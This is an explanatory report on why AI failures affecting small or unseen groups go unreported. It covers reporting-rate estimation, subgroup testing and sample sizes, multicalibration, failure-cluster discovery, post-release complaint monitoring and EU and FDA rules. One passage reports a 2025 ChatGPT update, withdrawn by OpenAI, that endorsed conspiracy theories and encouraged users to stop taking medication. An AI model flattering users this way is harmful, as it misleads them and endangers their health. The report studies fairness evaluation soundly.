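If reports of a problem arrive independently and at a steady rate, the average wait before anyone reports it is 1/λ.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each report ten fallen trees, and the waits for an inspector add up to 100 days in each. During those waits, residents of the first send 50 repeat reports, or 0.5 per tree per day, and residents of the second send 10, or 0.1 per tree per day. At those rates, a fallen tree goes unreported for an average of two days in the first neighbourhood and ten days in the second. If someone else clears an unreported tree after 14 days, the chance that the city never hears about it is e^(−14λ), where λ is the daily reporting rate. That chance is about 0.1% in the first neighbourhood and 25% in the second, so the second probably had about 13 fallen trees, although the city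 counted ten in both.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020, taking into account the type of problem, the level of risk and the condition of the tree. These are their estimates of the average time before anyone reported a problem:

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
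| Roots, sewers or pavements | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

The delay is about twice as long in Queens in every row because the model applies the same borough effect to every type of problem. Reporting rates differed by up to a factor of three between smaller areas. Reporting was faster in neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more college graduates and more white residents, and slower in those with more Black residents. Each of these differences was small. A one-standard-deviation increase in the white share of the population was associated with a reporting rate about 6% higher.

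Liu and colleagues measure how often people report each problem, not each person's willingness to report it. A tree that blocks a busy street has more witnesses than one on a quiet street, and population density was one of the strongest predictors of fast reporting. Adjusting for density changed the other associations little, but some of the twofold difference between Manhattan and Queens probably comes from differences in how many people pass by.

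The method also depends on several people independently encountering the same problem. Liu and colleagues say that it doesn't easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat. Many AI failures are private in this sense because only one person encounters them, as when an assistant misunderstands a name or a patient receives the wrong result. The city results show that reporting can be very unequal even for a fallen tree, which people can see and have no reason to blame on themselves, but these results can't be used to estimate a reporting rate for speech recognition or medicine.

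### Whether aggrieved groups report more

Some groups may report more of the AI failures they experience than other groups do. People who have faced discrimination may be quicker to suspect it, and they can learn where to complain from a campaign group or a news story. They may also blame bias for an error that affects everyone.

Disadvantage doesn't always reduce reporting. In the New York data, neighbourhoods with more Hispanic residents had slightly higher reporting rates. Bronx residents reported serious problems quickly, but the city was slow to fix them. Liu and colleagues also cite research from India in which marginalised communities tended to use formal channels to get government services, while dominant groups relied on informal ones.

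Over-reporting is easier to correct, though. If group B in the opening example had twice group A's reporting rate, it would send 216 reports instead of 15. It would then account for 30% of reports and 17% of failures, so the developer would overestimate group B's share of the problem. But engineers who investigated the reports could try to reproduce the failures and measure how common they were, whereas they have nothing to investigate when reports are missing.

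People also need to know that others share their problem before they can organise a complaint. Black users of a voice assistant can compare experiences and suspect a common cause. Patients with a collapsed lung and no chest drain don't see themselves as a group, and neither do people whose loan applications a model wrongly rejected because of an unusual work history. Grievance may lead people to report more of the failures that they can see and recognise as related, but it can't do much to increase reporting of the rest.

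The most direct way to find out how often people report visible failures is to ask a random sample of users whether the system has failed them and whether they told the company. If Liang and Wassink's questionnaire had listed telling the company as an option, it would have given a first estimate for dialect speakers. Asking speakers of mainstream English the same question would have shown which group reports more.

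## Testing for unseen groups before release

Complaints reach a developer late and unevenly, so the developer usually has to look for failures in unseen groups before release. If the developer can name a group, it can test the system on that group separately. If nobody listed the group but its members are in the test data, software may be able to find it. If its members aren't in the data, somebody has to recruit them.

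### Groups that the developer can name

A disaggregated evaluation can only measure performance for the groups someone has listed. Suppose a hospital in Miami wants software that turns consultations into written notes. If the developer starts from an existing speech collection, they will list the groups it has labels for, such as men, women and three age bands. If they start from the hospital's patients instead, they will also list people who speak English with a Haitian Creole accent and people recovering from strokes, and may discover that the collection contains neither.

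*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), a paper on using AI-generated answers in place of survey respondents, recommends that researchers define subgroups before they validate anything, and base them on the decision at hand instead of the data. *CIFA* (2026), an audit method for software that analyses faces, tests combinations of demographic group and picture context, because a system may fail a group only in some conditions.

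Small groups need more test cases than their share of users would give them. Oversampling them distorts the overall error rate, but the developer can correct this by weighting each group's error rate by its share of users.

The developer should report the worst group's result as well as the average, but the worst result is partly due to chance. Suppose a system has a true error rate of 4% in each of 40 groups, and the developer tests 50 people from each. There is an 87% chance that at least one group will show an error rate of 10% or more. The developer should retest the apparent worst group on new people before concluding that the system does worse on that group.

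A release rule can then block any update that makes a group's results worse. Running the old and new versions on the same cases reduces the number of cases needed to detect this. Suppose the old version fails on 40 of a group's 1,140 cases and the new version fails on 55. If these results came from two separate samples, a difference this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time. But if both versions ran on the same cases, and the new version fixed 10 of the old failures and introduced 25 new ones, those 35 changes would split this unevenly by chance only about 2% of the time.

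*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that equal results across groups are an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect real-world disparities. Equal results can also be misleading if the reference measurement is wrong for one group.

### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a system that fails on 2% of the majority fails on 4% of a smaller group. A standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

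n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. With rates of 4% and 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0196) / 0.0004, or about 1,140 people in each group. With 300 in each, the test would miss the doubled error rate about 70% of the time.

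If each participant cost $30, recruiting 1,140 members of a group directly would cost about $34,000. If the group made up 2% of users, finding that many members by randomly sampling users would cost about 50 times as much.

Testing combinations of groups quickly increases the number of people needed. A balanced panel of 5,700 people could include 1,140 from each of five ethnic groups, and the same people would provide more than enough men, women and members of four age bands. But combining ethnicity, sex and age produces 40 groups, which would need 45,600 people at 1,140 each. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations and would need more than a million people. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) calls it infeasible to cover every combination.

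Comparing many groups also produces more false alarms. If a system is equally accurate for all 40 groups and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the developer should expect two false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. The 1.96 in the formula then becomes about 3.23, and each group needs about 2,400 people instead of 1,140.

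A developer can reduce the cost by choosing a few combinations in advance for the full test and checking the rest only for failures to investigate further. Finding a common failure takes far fewer people than measuring a small difference. If a system fails on 20% of a group, 14 testers have a 96% chance of encountering the failure (1 − 0.8^14). Testing 14 people from each of the 40 groups would take 560 people. This would catch the sort of failure that makes a product unusable, but would probably miss a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4%.

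### Combinations that nobody listed

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, show how a system can pass a test on every listed group and still treat their combinations very differently. In their example, a model approves every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. If the four groups are equally large, the approval rates are:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
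|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who checks race and sex separately sees 50% for every race and for each sex. The example is extreme, but *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that common methods for making models fairer often equalise results for single traits but leave large gaps for combinations of traits.

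Kearns and colleagues therefore audit a very large collection of overlapping groups, such as every group that some combination of recorded traits can describe. The collection has to exclude arbitrary groups, because any imperfect model is "unfair" to the group consisting of everyone it got wrong. For false positives, they require every group g in the collection to satisfy

size(g) × gap(g) ≤ γ

The size is the share of the whole population that is in the group and has a negative correct answer. The gap is the difference between the group's false positive rate and the overall rate, and γ is the tolerance the auditor chooses.

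To find the group for which the system breaks this rule most badly, the auditor can train a second model to predict, from protected traits alone, which people whose correct answer is negative the system will wrongly flag. If the second model does better than chance, the traits it relies on describe a group with an unusual false positive rate. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient method can find such a group in every case. But ordinary learning methods often succeed in practice, and the researchers used them to audit groups defined by 18 traits in a dataset about crime in US communities. They also turned the search into a way of training a fairer model, in which one algorithm repeatedly searches for the worst-treated group and another adjusts the model in response.

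The rule has a serious weakness for small groups. Suppose γ is 0.005. A group of size 50% fails if its false positive rate is more than one percentage point from the overall rate, but a group of size 1% passes even if its rate is 50 points higher. Kearns and colleagues say that the allowance is necessary because nobody can measure a tiny group's rate precisely from a limited sample. The allowance is also why their method can check so many groups without the enormous samples calculated above. An auditor who cares about small groups should report the gap itself and its uncertainty. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) does something similar by dividing each group's error by the group's size before picking the worst.

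Multicalibration, the subject of that paper, applies the same idea to predicted probabilities. A model is calibrated if outcomes it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) point out in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* that a model can be calibrated for a group even if it makes the same prediction for everyone in it. Suppose half of a group's loan applicants have an 80% chance of repaying and the other half have a 20% chance. A lender's model that gives everyone 50% is calibrated for the group, but it badly underestimates the half who are likely to repay.

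A model is multicalibrated if its predictions are accurate, within a margin α, at each score level in every group in a large collection. The procedure starts with any model and checks each group at each score level. If the collection includes people with steady jobs, and those scored at 50% actually repay 80% of the time, the procedure raises their scores. It repeats this process until no discrepancy exceeds the margin. Each correction moves the predictions closer to the truth on average, so the final model is at least as accurate as the original.

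The number of examples needed rises slowly as groups are added to the collection, but steeply as the smallest group gets smaller. In the simplest bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give, it grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and with the sixth power of one over the smallest group's share, so halving that share multiplies the requirement by 64. They improve on this bound, but their guarantee still covers only groups above a minimum size.

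Companies have been slow to adopt the method. *MCGrad* (2025), which reports on its use in commercial systems, found that many engineers struggled to say which groups to protect. The paper's algorithm doesn't require them to specify groups, and it also improved accuracy.

Both kinds of audit can search only the traits in the records and the people in the sample. When a lender's records don't include disability, an audit can find a problem affecting disabled applicants only if some other recorded trait happens to identify them. If the data contains no disabled applicants, the audit can't find the problem.

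### Failures without a name

Images and recordings may contain information about a group even when nobody has labelled that group. A discovery method converts each image into a list of numbers that describes its contents, adds the tested model's predictions, and sorts similar cases into clusters. An engineer then looks at the clusters with the most errors and tries to work out what the cases in each one have in common.

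To measure how often this works, researchers train a model to fail on a particular group and check whether the method finds it. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, did this with simple computer-drawn shapes and with photographs. For the drawings, they counted a planted failure as found if the matching clusters together contained at least 80% of the affected images and at least 80% of the images in each of those clusters were affected. For the photographs, they lowered both thresholds to 50%.

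| Discovery method | Planted failures found, drawings | Planted failures found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

Even with the easier standard, the best method missed about half of the failures in photographs. The methods also did worse when a model had several failures at once, which is presumably normal. Most did worse when the affected group was narrower, such as elephants with people instead of all zebras.

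Newer methods seem better, but researchers usually give them an easier test. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) looked at the ten most typical images in the cluster that best matched each known failure. With their own method, an average of 78 to 100% of these images belonged to the right group, depending on the dataset and the model, compared with 41 to 86% for Domino and at most 25% for Spotlight. Ten clear examples may be enough to show an engineer what is wrong, but a method could score perfectly on this test while leaving most of a group's failures in other clusters. The new method also needs images labelled with traits such as hair colour or background, so somebody still has to think of the traits that might matter.

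Unseen groups are harder to find in medical images. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, planted three kinds of failure in chest X-ray models. When they clustered cases using only the images, 57 to 67% of the ten most typical cases in the best cluster belonged to the affected group. For the failure caused by wrong training labels, clustering worked no better than looking at all the model's mistakes together. Adding the radiologists' reports or details of how staff took the X-ray often helped, especially when those details directly recorded the cause. The affected group made up 20% of every main test set, far more than most unseen groups would, and the results improved when the researchers raised its share to 30%.

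As *HiBug2* (2025) points out, there is no complete list of real failures to check against, so nobody can calculate what share of them a method has found. The best available evidence is whether the clusters make sense and lead to an improvement. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, the model found 47% of enlarged hearts overall but only about 10% in a cluster made up largely of men with a high body mass index. The highest share in any cluster was 98%. Part of this range comes from the clustering method, which sorts images partly by the model's own scores and so tends to create some clusters where the model almost always reports an enlarged heart and others where it rarely does.

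Seven of the 15 clusters in that study had at least one important feature that the researchers couldn't identify, even with unusually detailed records. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) raises the same objection to discovery methods in general, that doctors may be unable to tell what the groups are. But one cluster with poor results contained many patients with pacemakers. After the researchers retrained the model to do better on this cluster, its accuracy on patients with pacemakers, averaged over those with and without enlarged hearts, rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The improvement is uncertain because they had labels for only 200 test images.

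After finding a cluster of examples on which a model fails, developers still need to test the model on new examples of the same kind. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly classifies 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors might return only the other 10%, and the engineer would conclude that the model always fails on such pictures. Testing the model on new pictures of zebras with people would correct the mistake. If a cluster does represent a real group of people, the developer can name it and add it to the regular tests.

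### People missing from the data

Developers cannot learn from existing data how a system treats people missing from that data, so they have to find those people. The most controlled way is to recruit a panel, as the UK laboratory did to test the police face search. The developer can choose how many people come from each group, obtain their consent and record a reliable reference measurement. But panels draw on people who are easy to recruit, such as the laboratory's police cadets and actors, who may differ from the people on whom the system will be used.

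A community can also build the test itself. Its members know which names, phrases and situations matter to them, and they can decide what counts as a serious error, which for a voice assistant might be calling the wrong cousin. Many developers can use the same good test set, so the cost per system may be low. Its makers should keep part of it private, because a model trained on the questions can score well without serving the community any better.

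Bias bounties pay members of the public for failures they find. Twitter ran one in 2021 for its picture-cropping software, after it had already compared the crops by race and gender. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered computer-generated faces and showed that the software favoured ones that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other prize-winning entries found that it could crop out people with white hair or disabilities, and that it favoured Latin script over Arabic. The prizes totalled $7,000, including $3,500 for the winner, although staff time and access to the software must have cost more.

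This result is encouraging because several of the findings concerned traits that the company's own comparison had left out. But it is only one contest, and anyone could run the software on their own pictures, which most people can't do with a police database or a hospital's model. A bounty also attracts people with technical skills and spare time, who may not belong to the groups most affected. It produces examples instead of error rates, so the developer still needs a panel to find out how common each failure is.

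### Saying who was not tested

Some groups will remain untested whatever the developer does, but the developer can at least disclose this in a coverage statement. For each group the developer expects among the users, the statement would give the number of people tested, the measured error rate and the highest error rate the test can't rule out. It would also list the expected groups that have no results of their own, such as people of mixed ethnicity in the UK face search test.

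If a product's documentation has a blank entry for an untested group, buyers can see what to ask for and are less likely to confuse "no test" with "no known problems". But nobody has to act on it. A hospital may buy the product anyway, and the patient will probably never see the document. Developers also have little reason to disclose unflattering gaps unless their competitors must do the same.

The stronger option is to release the system only for the groups it has been shown to serve. This is practical for languages, age ranges or types of camera, which a product can usually check. It is much less practical for ethnicity or dialect, where a restriction would require the product to classify its users and could amount to discrimination. Exclusion can also leave some people worse off, because they may prefer a poor product to none.

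Developers can limit a release by sending uncertain cases to a person. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* suggests that a hospital could have a radiologist read the X-rays of men with a high body mass index while the software handles other patients. But the excluded patients get worse service if the specialist is a day's journey away. A temporary restriction may also become permanent if nobody has to pay for the missing tests, so a limited release should come with a date for testing the remaining groups.

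### Privacy and distrust

To compare groups, a developer usually has to know who belongs to each one. European data protection law gives special protection to data about ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other things. The list in *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu does not include age or sex, so data about them is easier to use. This may be one reason developers test by age and sex more often than by religion or disability.

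The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. The new Article 4a lets developers and users of any AI system process protected kinds of data, in exceptional cases, to find and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do this. Anyone relying on the exception must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must keep the protected data secure.

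Two of the conditions make repeated testing harder. Developers must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, but they need the same test cases to check whether the next version brings the bias back. They also must not share the data with anyone else, which makes it harder for an outside auditor to repeat the test. A recruited panel whose members give explicit consent may be easier to use, because consent can provide a separate legal basis.

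Even when the law allows data collection, people may not agree to take part. Face scans collected to make a phone more accurate could also improve police surveillance, and people who have been harmed by that surveillance may not want to contribute. Developers have sometimes given them good reason to refuse. Google had contractors collect face scans from people with dark skin so that its face unlocking would work better for them. In 2019, the New York Daily News reported that the contractors had offered people $5 gift cards, including homeless people in Atlanta, and that some workers had been told to hide that they were recording faces.

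Refusals also affect the results, because if the members of a group who distrust the developer stay away, the panel will consist of those who trust it, and they may differ from the others in age, dialect or health. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* warns that when selection distorts the data like this, comparisons between groups may be invalid unless the evaluator can say how the selection happened. Paying people properly, letting them withdraw their data and allowing a community organisation to hold it would probably bring in more of those who now refuse. However, most of the dialect speakers Liang and Wassink surveyed were willing to help.

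### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act will make some testing compulsory, but the July amendment postponed the main duties from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices.

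From then on, providers must test a high-risk system before they put it on the market, using measures and thresholds set in advance. Their test data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system is meant to be used. They must look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct them. Where appropriate, they must also report in the instructions how well the system performs for specific groups. This comes close to requiring a coverage statement, but it doesn't clearly require providers to list untested groups.

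The Act sets no minimum number of people per group and no maximum gap between groups. A provider could test 20 members of a group, see no failures and call the result satisfactory, unless the standards still in preparation demand more. The European Commission may also limit some of the Act's requirements for products with their own safety laws, where those laws give equal or better protection. It has until August 2027 to specify which.

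Many existing systems will remain exempt for longer, because a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using an old hiring tool indefinitely. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. An ordinary voice assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk. Its developer may use Article 4a to look for bias against speakers of a dialect, but the article explicitly creates no obligation to do so.

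## Finding failures after release

After release, the cheapest way to learn whom a system fails is to count complaints. If groups report at different rates, though, the count can hide even a large harm. Suppose a group makes up 5% of users, and its members suffer harm four times as often as everyone else. Its share of the reports depends on how readily they report:

| Group's reporting rate, relative to everyone else's | Group's share of reports |
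|---|---|
| Equal | 17.4% |
| Half | 9.5% |
| A quarter | 5.0% |
| A tenth | 2.1% |

A group that makes up 5% of users and suffers harm four times as often as others will send only 5% of the reports if its members report harm a quarter as readily. If they report it a tenth as readily, the group will look better served than other users. Collecting more reports would not help, because the group's share would stay the same. If a group makes up a share x of users, suffers harm h times as often as others and reports it r times as readily, its share of the reports is xhr/(xhr + 1 − x). This equals x when h × r = 1, so the reports don't show the group's higher rate of harm.

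### Comparing shares of reports and users

Reports can still be useful if someone analyses them together. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* proposes that anyone affected by a particular system should be able to report a specific experience with it. That includes people who never chose to use it, such as loan applicants or patients whose doctor uses an AI note-taker. A report might contain only the person's demographic group, or also a description and a transcript. The developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outside body would collect the reports, look for patterns as new reports arrive, and act on certain patterns.

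Users sometimes report failures informally, on social media. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT about a week after release, when users complained that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. But that fault affected all kinds of users and produced entertaining posts. A voice assistant that mishears Haitian Creole names is unlikely to attract as much attention.

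Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, provide a statistical test that flags a group if its share of such reports is more than β times its share of users. If no group reports harm more than b times as readily as the average, a flagged group suffers at least β/b times the average harm. For example, if β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, the group suffers at least 1.4 times the average.

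The assumption about b limits only over-reporting, so it helps avoid wrongly flagging a group that complains a lot but doesn't help detect harm to a group that rarely complains. If β is 2, the group in the opening example needs more than 10% of the reports to be flagged. It easily exceeds 10% if it reports as readily as everyone else, but falls just short if it reports half as readily, even though its members suffer the same harm. Separate evidence about reporting, such as a survey, would help. If it showed that the group reported harm half as readily as average, a 5% share of the reports would already imply twice the average harm.

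### A test that allows repeated looks

An ordinary statistical test limits the chance of a false alarm for a single look at the data. Someone who repeats it after every new report will probably get a false alarm eventually. Dai and colleagues avoid this with sequential tests, which remain valid however often anyone looks. The one that worked best overall is like a gambler who starts with $1 and, with each new report, bets that the group is above the limit.

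Suppose the limit is 10% of reports. One bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.9 if the next report comes from the group and by 0.9 if it doesn't. If the group sends exactly 10% of the reports, the gambler breaks even on average, since 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1. A gambler who can at best break even on average has at most a 10% chance of ever turning $1 into $10, however long they play, so an alarm set at $10 has at most a 10% chance of ever going off falsely. With 29 groups to watch, the threshold has to be $290 to keep the chance of any false alarm to at most 10%.

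If the group in the opening example reported as readily as everyone else, the gambler would reach $290 after roughly 230 reports. If the group suffered the same fourfold harm but made up only 1% of users, the gambler would need about 800 reports. Small groups therefore wait longer for an alarm even when they report as readily as others. The actual method also adjusts the size of the bet as reports come in.

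### Vaccine reports and mortgage refusals

Dai and colleagues tried their tests on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, the US government's database of suspected vaccine side effects. The researchers replayed them in the order they had arrived and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports. The betting method with a β of 2 would have flagged them on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. Boys aged 12 to 17 would have followed on 8 May, after 241 reports.

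The studies that confirmed the risk to young men came later, so the test might have flagged it sooner. But the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, and the law requires health professionals and manufacturers to report some cases, so the data didn't depend on patients alone. The VAERS reports also didn't include race or ethnicity, so the test could not have flagged a racial group.

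The second experiment used mortgage applications from 2019 to three of the largest US lenders. Here the harm was being refused a loan despite having low debts relative to income. Nobody had reported these refusals to a database, so the researchers simulated reports from 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. These are the average results for the betting method:

| Who was most likely to report a refusal | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | Harm in first flagged group, relative to average | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | Harm in first flagged group, relative to average |
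|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with low debts | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All refused applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with high debts | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test found groups that had actually suffered more harm, even when most reports came from people with a weaker case. But with a demanding β it needed thousands of reports, and a small lender may only ever receive a few hundred. The simulation also left out the most important difficulty, which is that a group may stay silent because it distrusts the lender or doesn't know where to complain. In the simulation, an applicant's chance of reporting depended on their debts, not directly on their race, sex or age.

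### Looking without waiting for complaints

People seldom report failures, even when they have a convenient way to do so. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied software that writes up medical consultations at a large US hospital system. Doctors could comment on each note inside the app, but did so for only 467 of 50,123 consultations. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never commented, and one sent 151 comments, almost a third of the total. Many of the comments concerned serious errors, such as wrong drug names and doses. The researchers warn that a lack of comments doesn't mean doctors are satisfied, because a doctor may correct a note without reporting the mistake.

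The most thorough alternative is to check a random sample of cases against an independent reference measurement. For example, someone listens to the recording, or a second radiologist reads the scan without seeing the software's answer. This avoids every break in the reporting chain, because the affected person doesn't have to notice the failure or do anything about it. In the earlier example of two groups with unequal reporting, 1,000 people in group B experienced a failure, but the developer received only 15 reports. Checking 200 randomly chosen users from each group would reveal about 40 failures in group B and 10 in group A. The reference must not have the same fault as the system, so a second oximeter of the same design would be unsuitable for checking the first.

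Random checks are harder when the system's decision prevents anyone from seeing the outcome. A lender can check its refusals by approving a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would otherwise have refused. In the earlier lending example, 45% of refused applicants in group A and 76% of those in group B would have repaid. If the lender approved 50 refused applicants from each group, about 22 in group A and 38 in group B would repay, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The lender would also have about 40 unpaid loans. Few people would want a court to run a similar check by releasing randomly chosen defendants whom it considered dangerous.

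A developer can recover the reports it loses when dissatisfied users leave by contacting people who have stopped using the product. In the earlier example of a shrinking minority, the minority made up 10% of users but 31% of those who left in one round (200 of 650). A developer who knew which group each user belonged to could see this before contacting anyone, and could then call a random sample of former users to find out why they left. Some will not answer, and the sample will miss people who never signed up because a friend had a bad experience. The method also cannot be used for systems that people cannot leave, such as a police database.

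Paid panels help when people notice failures but don't report them. Members of underrepresented groups use the product for several months and record what goes wrong. The panel gives them a way to report failures, and the pay gives them a reason. If people from other groups do the same tasks, the comparison can also show members who blame themselves that the system is at fault. Panel members may gradually adapt their speech to the system, so the developer should replace some of them regularly.

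A developer can also track how often people repeat or abandon a request, which catches failures that users notice but don't report. Suppose two groups each complete 100 voice commands, but one needs 110 attempts and the other 180. A log of completed commands makes the groups look equal, although 91% of the first group's attempts succeed and only 56% of the second's. For medical note-taking software, a similar measure is how much of each note the doctor rewrites. Background noise also causes retries, so someone still has to listen to a sample of the recordings. Tracking retries also misses wrong answers that users believe.

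### Notice and logs

People can't report problems with a system they don't know about, so they need to be told that a system played a part in a decision about them, what result it produced and where they can challenge it. Checking their complaints requires logs of the input, the output, the software version, the threshold and what staff did with the result.

Both were weak in the UK police face search. According to The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025), the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners complained that people had known of the failures for some time but had not told the communities affected. The association also said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". The lack of evidence is weak reassurance because people rarely knew about the searches and police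 records were incomplete.

Police can't notify a suspect in the middle of an investigation, though they could do so afterwards. Notice also doesn't reveal errors. A patient who knows that software read their X-ray still can't tell that it missed a tumour. Whenever a hospital diagnoses a cancer, it could check the logs for the software's results on the patient's earlier scans. This would find missed cancers without anyone having to complain, but only in patients whom doctors eventually diagnosed.

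The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. Organisations that use stand-alone high-risk systems in decisions about people will also have to tell those people that they are doing so, though separate rules apply to law enforcement. The July 2026 amendment postponed both duties.

### Reporting through someone else

Someone who would never fill in a company's form may tell a nurse, a union representative or a community group about a problem. These intermediaries can notice when several people have had the same experience and report it without naming anyone. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* cites FairFare, which gathers pay data from ride-hailing drivers for labour organisers. Its statistics helped drivers organise and influenced legislation. In another project, Mozilla asked volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching.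 The reports showed that the recommendation algorithm served non-English speakers worst, which no single volunteer could have known.

Intermediaries can also miss some groups. *Observed Versus Expected Distribution of Patient Self-Reported Race and Ethnicity* examines safety reports that staff at a US hospital filed about obstetric and gynaecological patients. Staff filed significantly fewer reports than expected about Asian patients and patients who had declined to give their race. These patients may have had fewer safety problems, or staff may have noticed or recorded fewer of the problems they had. A developer who relies on clinics or unions therefore still needs random checks.

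### What existing channels have found

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some are inherently hard to classify and that some uncertainty about what happened is unavoidable. Most entries in such collections come from the news and cover many different systems, so there is no population of users to compare them with. The database does record the racial gap in the UK police face search, but it drew on press coverage of the laboratory's test, which had already found the gap.

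US law requires manufacturers of medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again, and the FDA collects these reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. Their makers may be more diligent about reporting, so these products aren't necessarily the worst. MAUDE doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from its reports.

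None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not indicate whether the person reporting was a health professional. But complete forms would not solve the main problem, which is that the system deals with individual events. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 have it. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, because an 80% chance allows for some healthy patients. The fault is visible only across all 100. Babic and colleagues point out that a difference in error rates between racial groups is also visible only across many cases. And if doctors ignore a tool because they find it useless, nobody has to report it.

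An absence of reports is also poor evidence of safety. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices. They found no records for 826 of them, yet these devices accounted for 22 of the 43 recalls. Reports were still associated with recalls. Half of the 16 devices found in both sources had been recalled, compared with 2.7% of those found in neither. The researchers matched records by product and company name, so they may have missed some.

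The FDA has since begun replacing its separate databases with one platform that publishes reports in real time. It planned to move MAUDE's reports there by the end of May 2026, according to its announcement, *FDA Launches New Adverse Event Look-Up Tool*. The platform should make patterns easier to search for, but it won't reveal a gap between groups if the reports don't record which group each patient belonged to.

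In outside flaw reporting, researchers or users who don't work for the developer send it evidence of a particular fault, sometimes for a reward. Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form and procedure for this in 2025. Outside reporting suits faults that one person can demonstrate, as the winner of Twitter's bias bounty did. But most schemes handle each report separately, so they don't show whom a fault affects most.

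### Duties in the European Union

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release. Article 73 requires them to notify national authorities of serious incidents, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains. These include deaths, serious harm to health and major disruption of critical infrastructure, according to 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025). The Act's definition also covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which could include discrimination.

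For unseen groups, Article 72 could be the more useful of the two. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects one group twice as often as others may never cause an event that anyone recognises as an incident, but the difference would show up in performance data if the provider broke the data down by group.

The start dates for these duties are partly unsettled. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, both articles have applied since 2 August 2026 to high-risk AI in some products that have their own safety laws. But the rules for deciding which of these products count as high-risk don't apply until August 2028, and it isn't clear how to reconcile the two dates. For stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, the main high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

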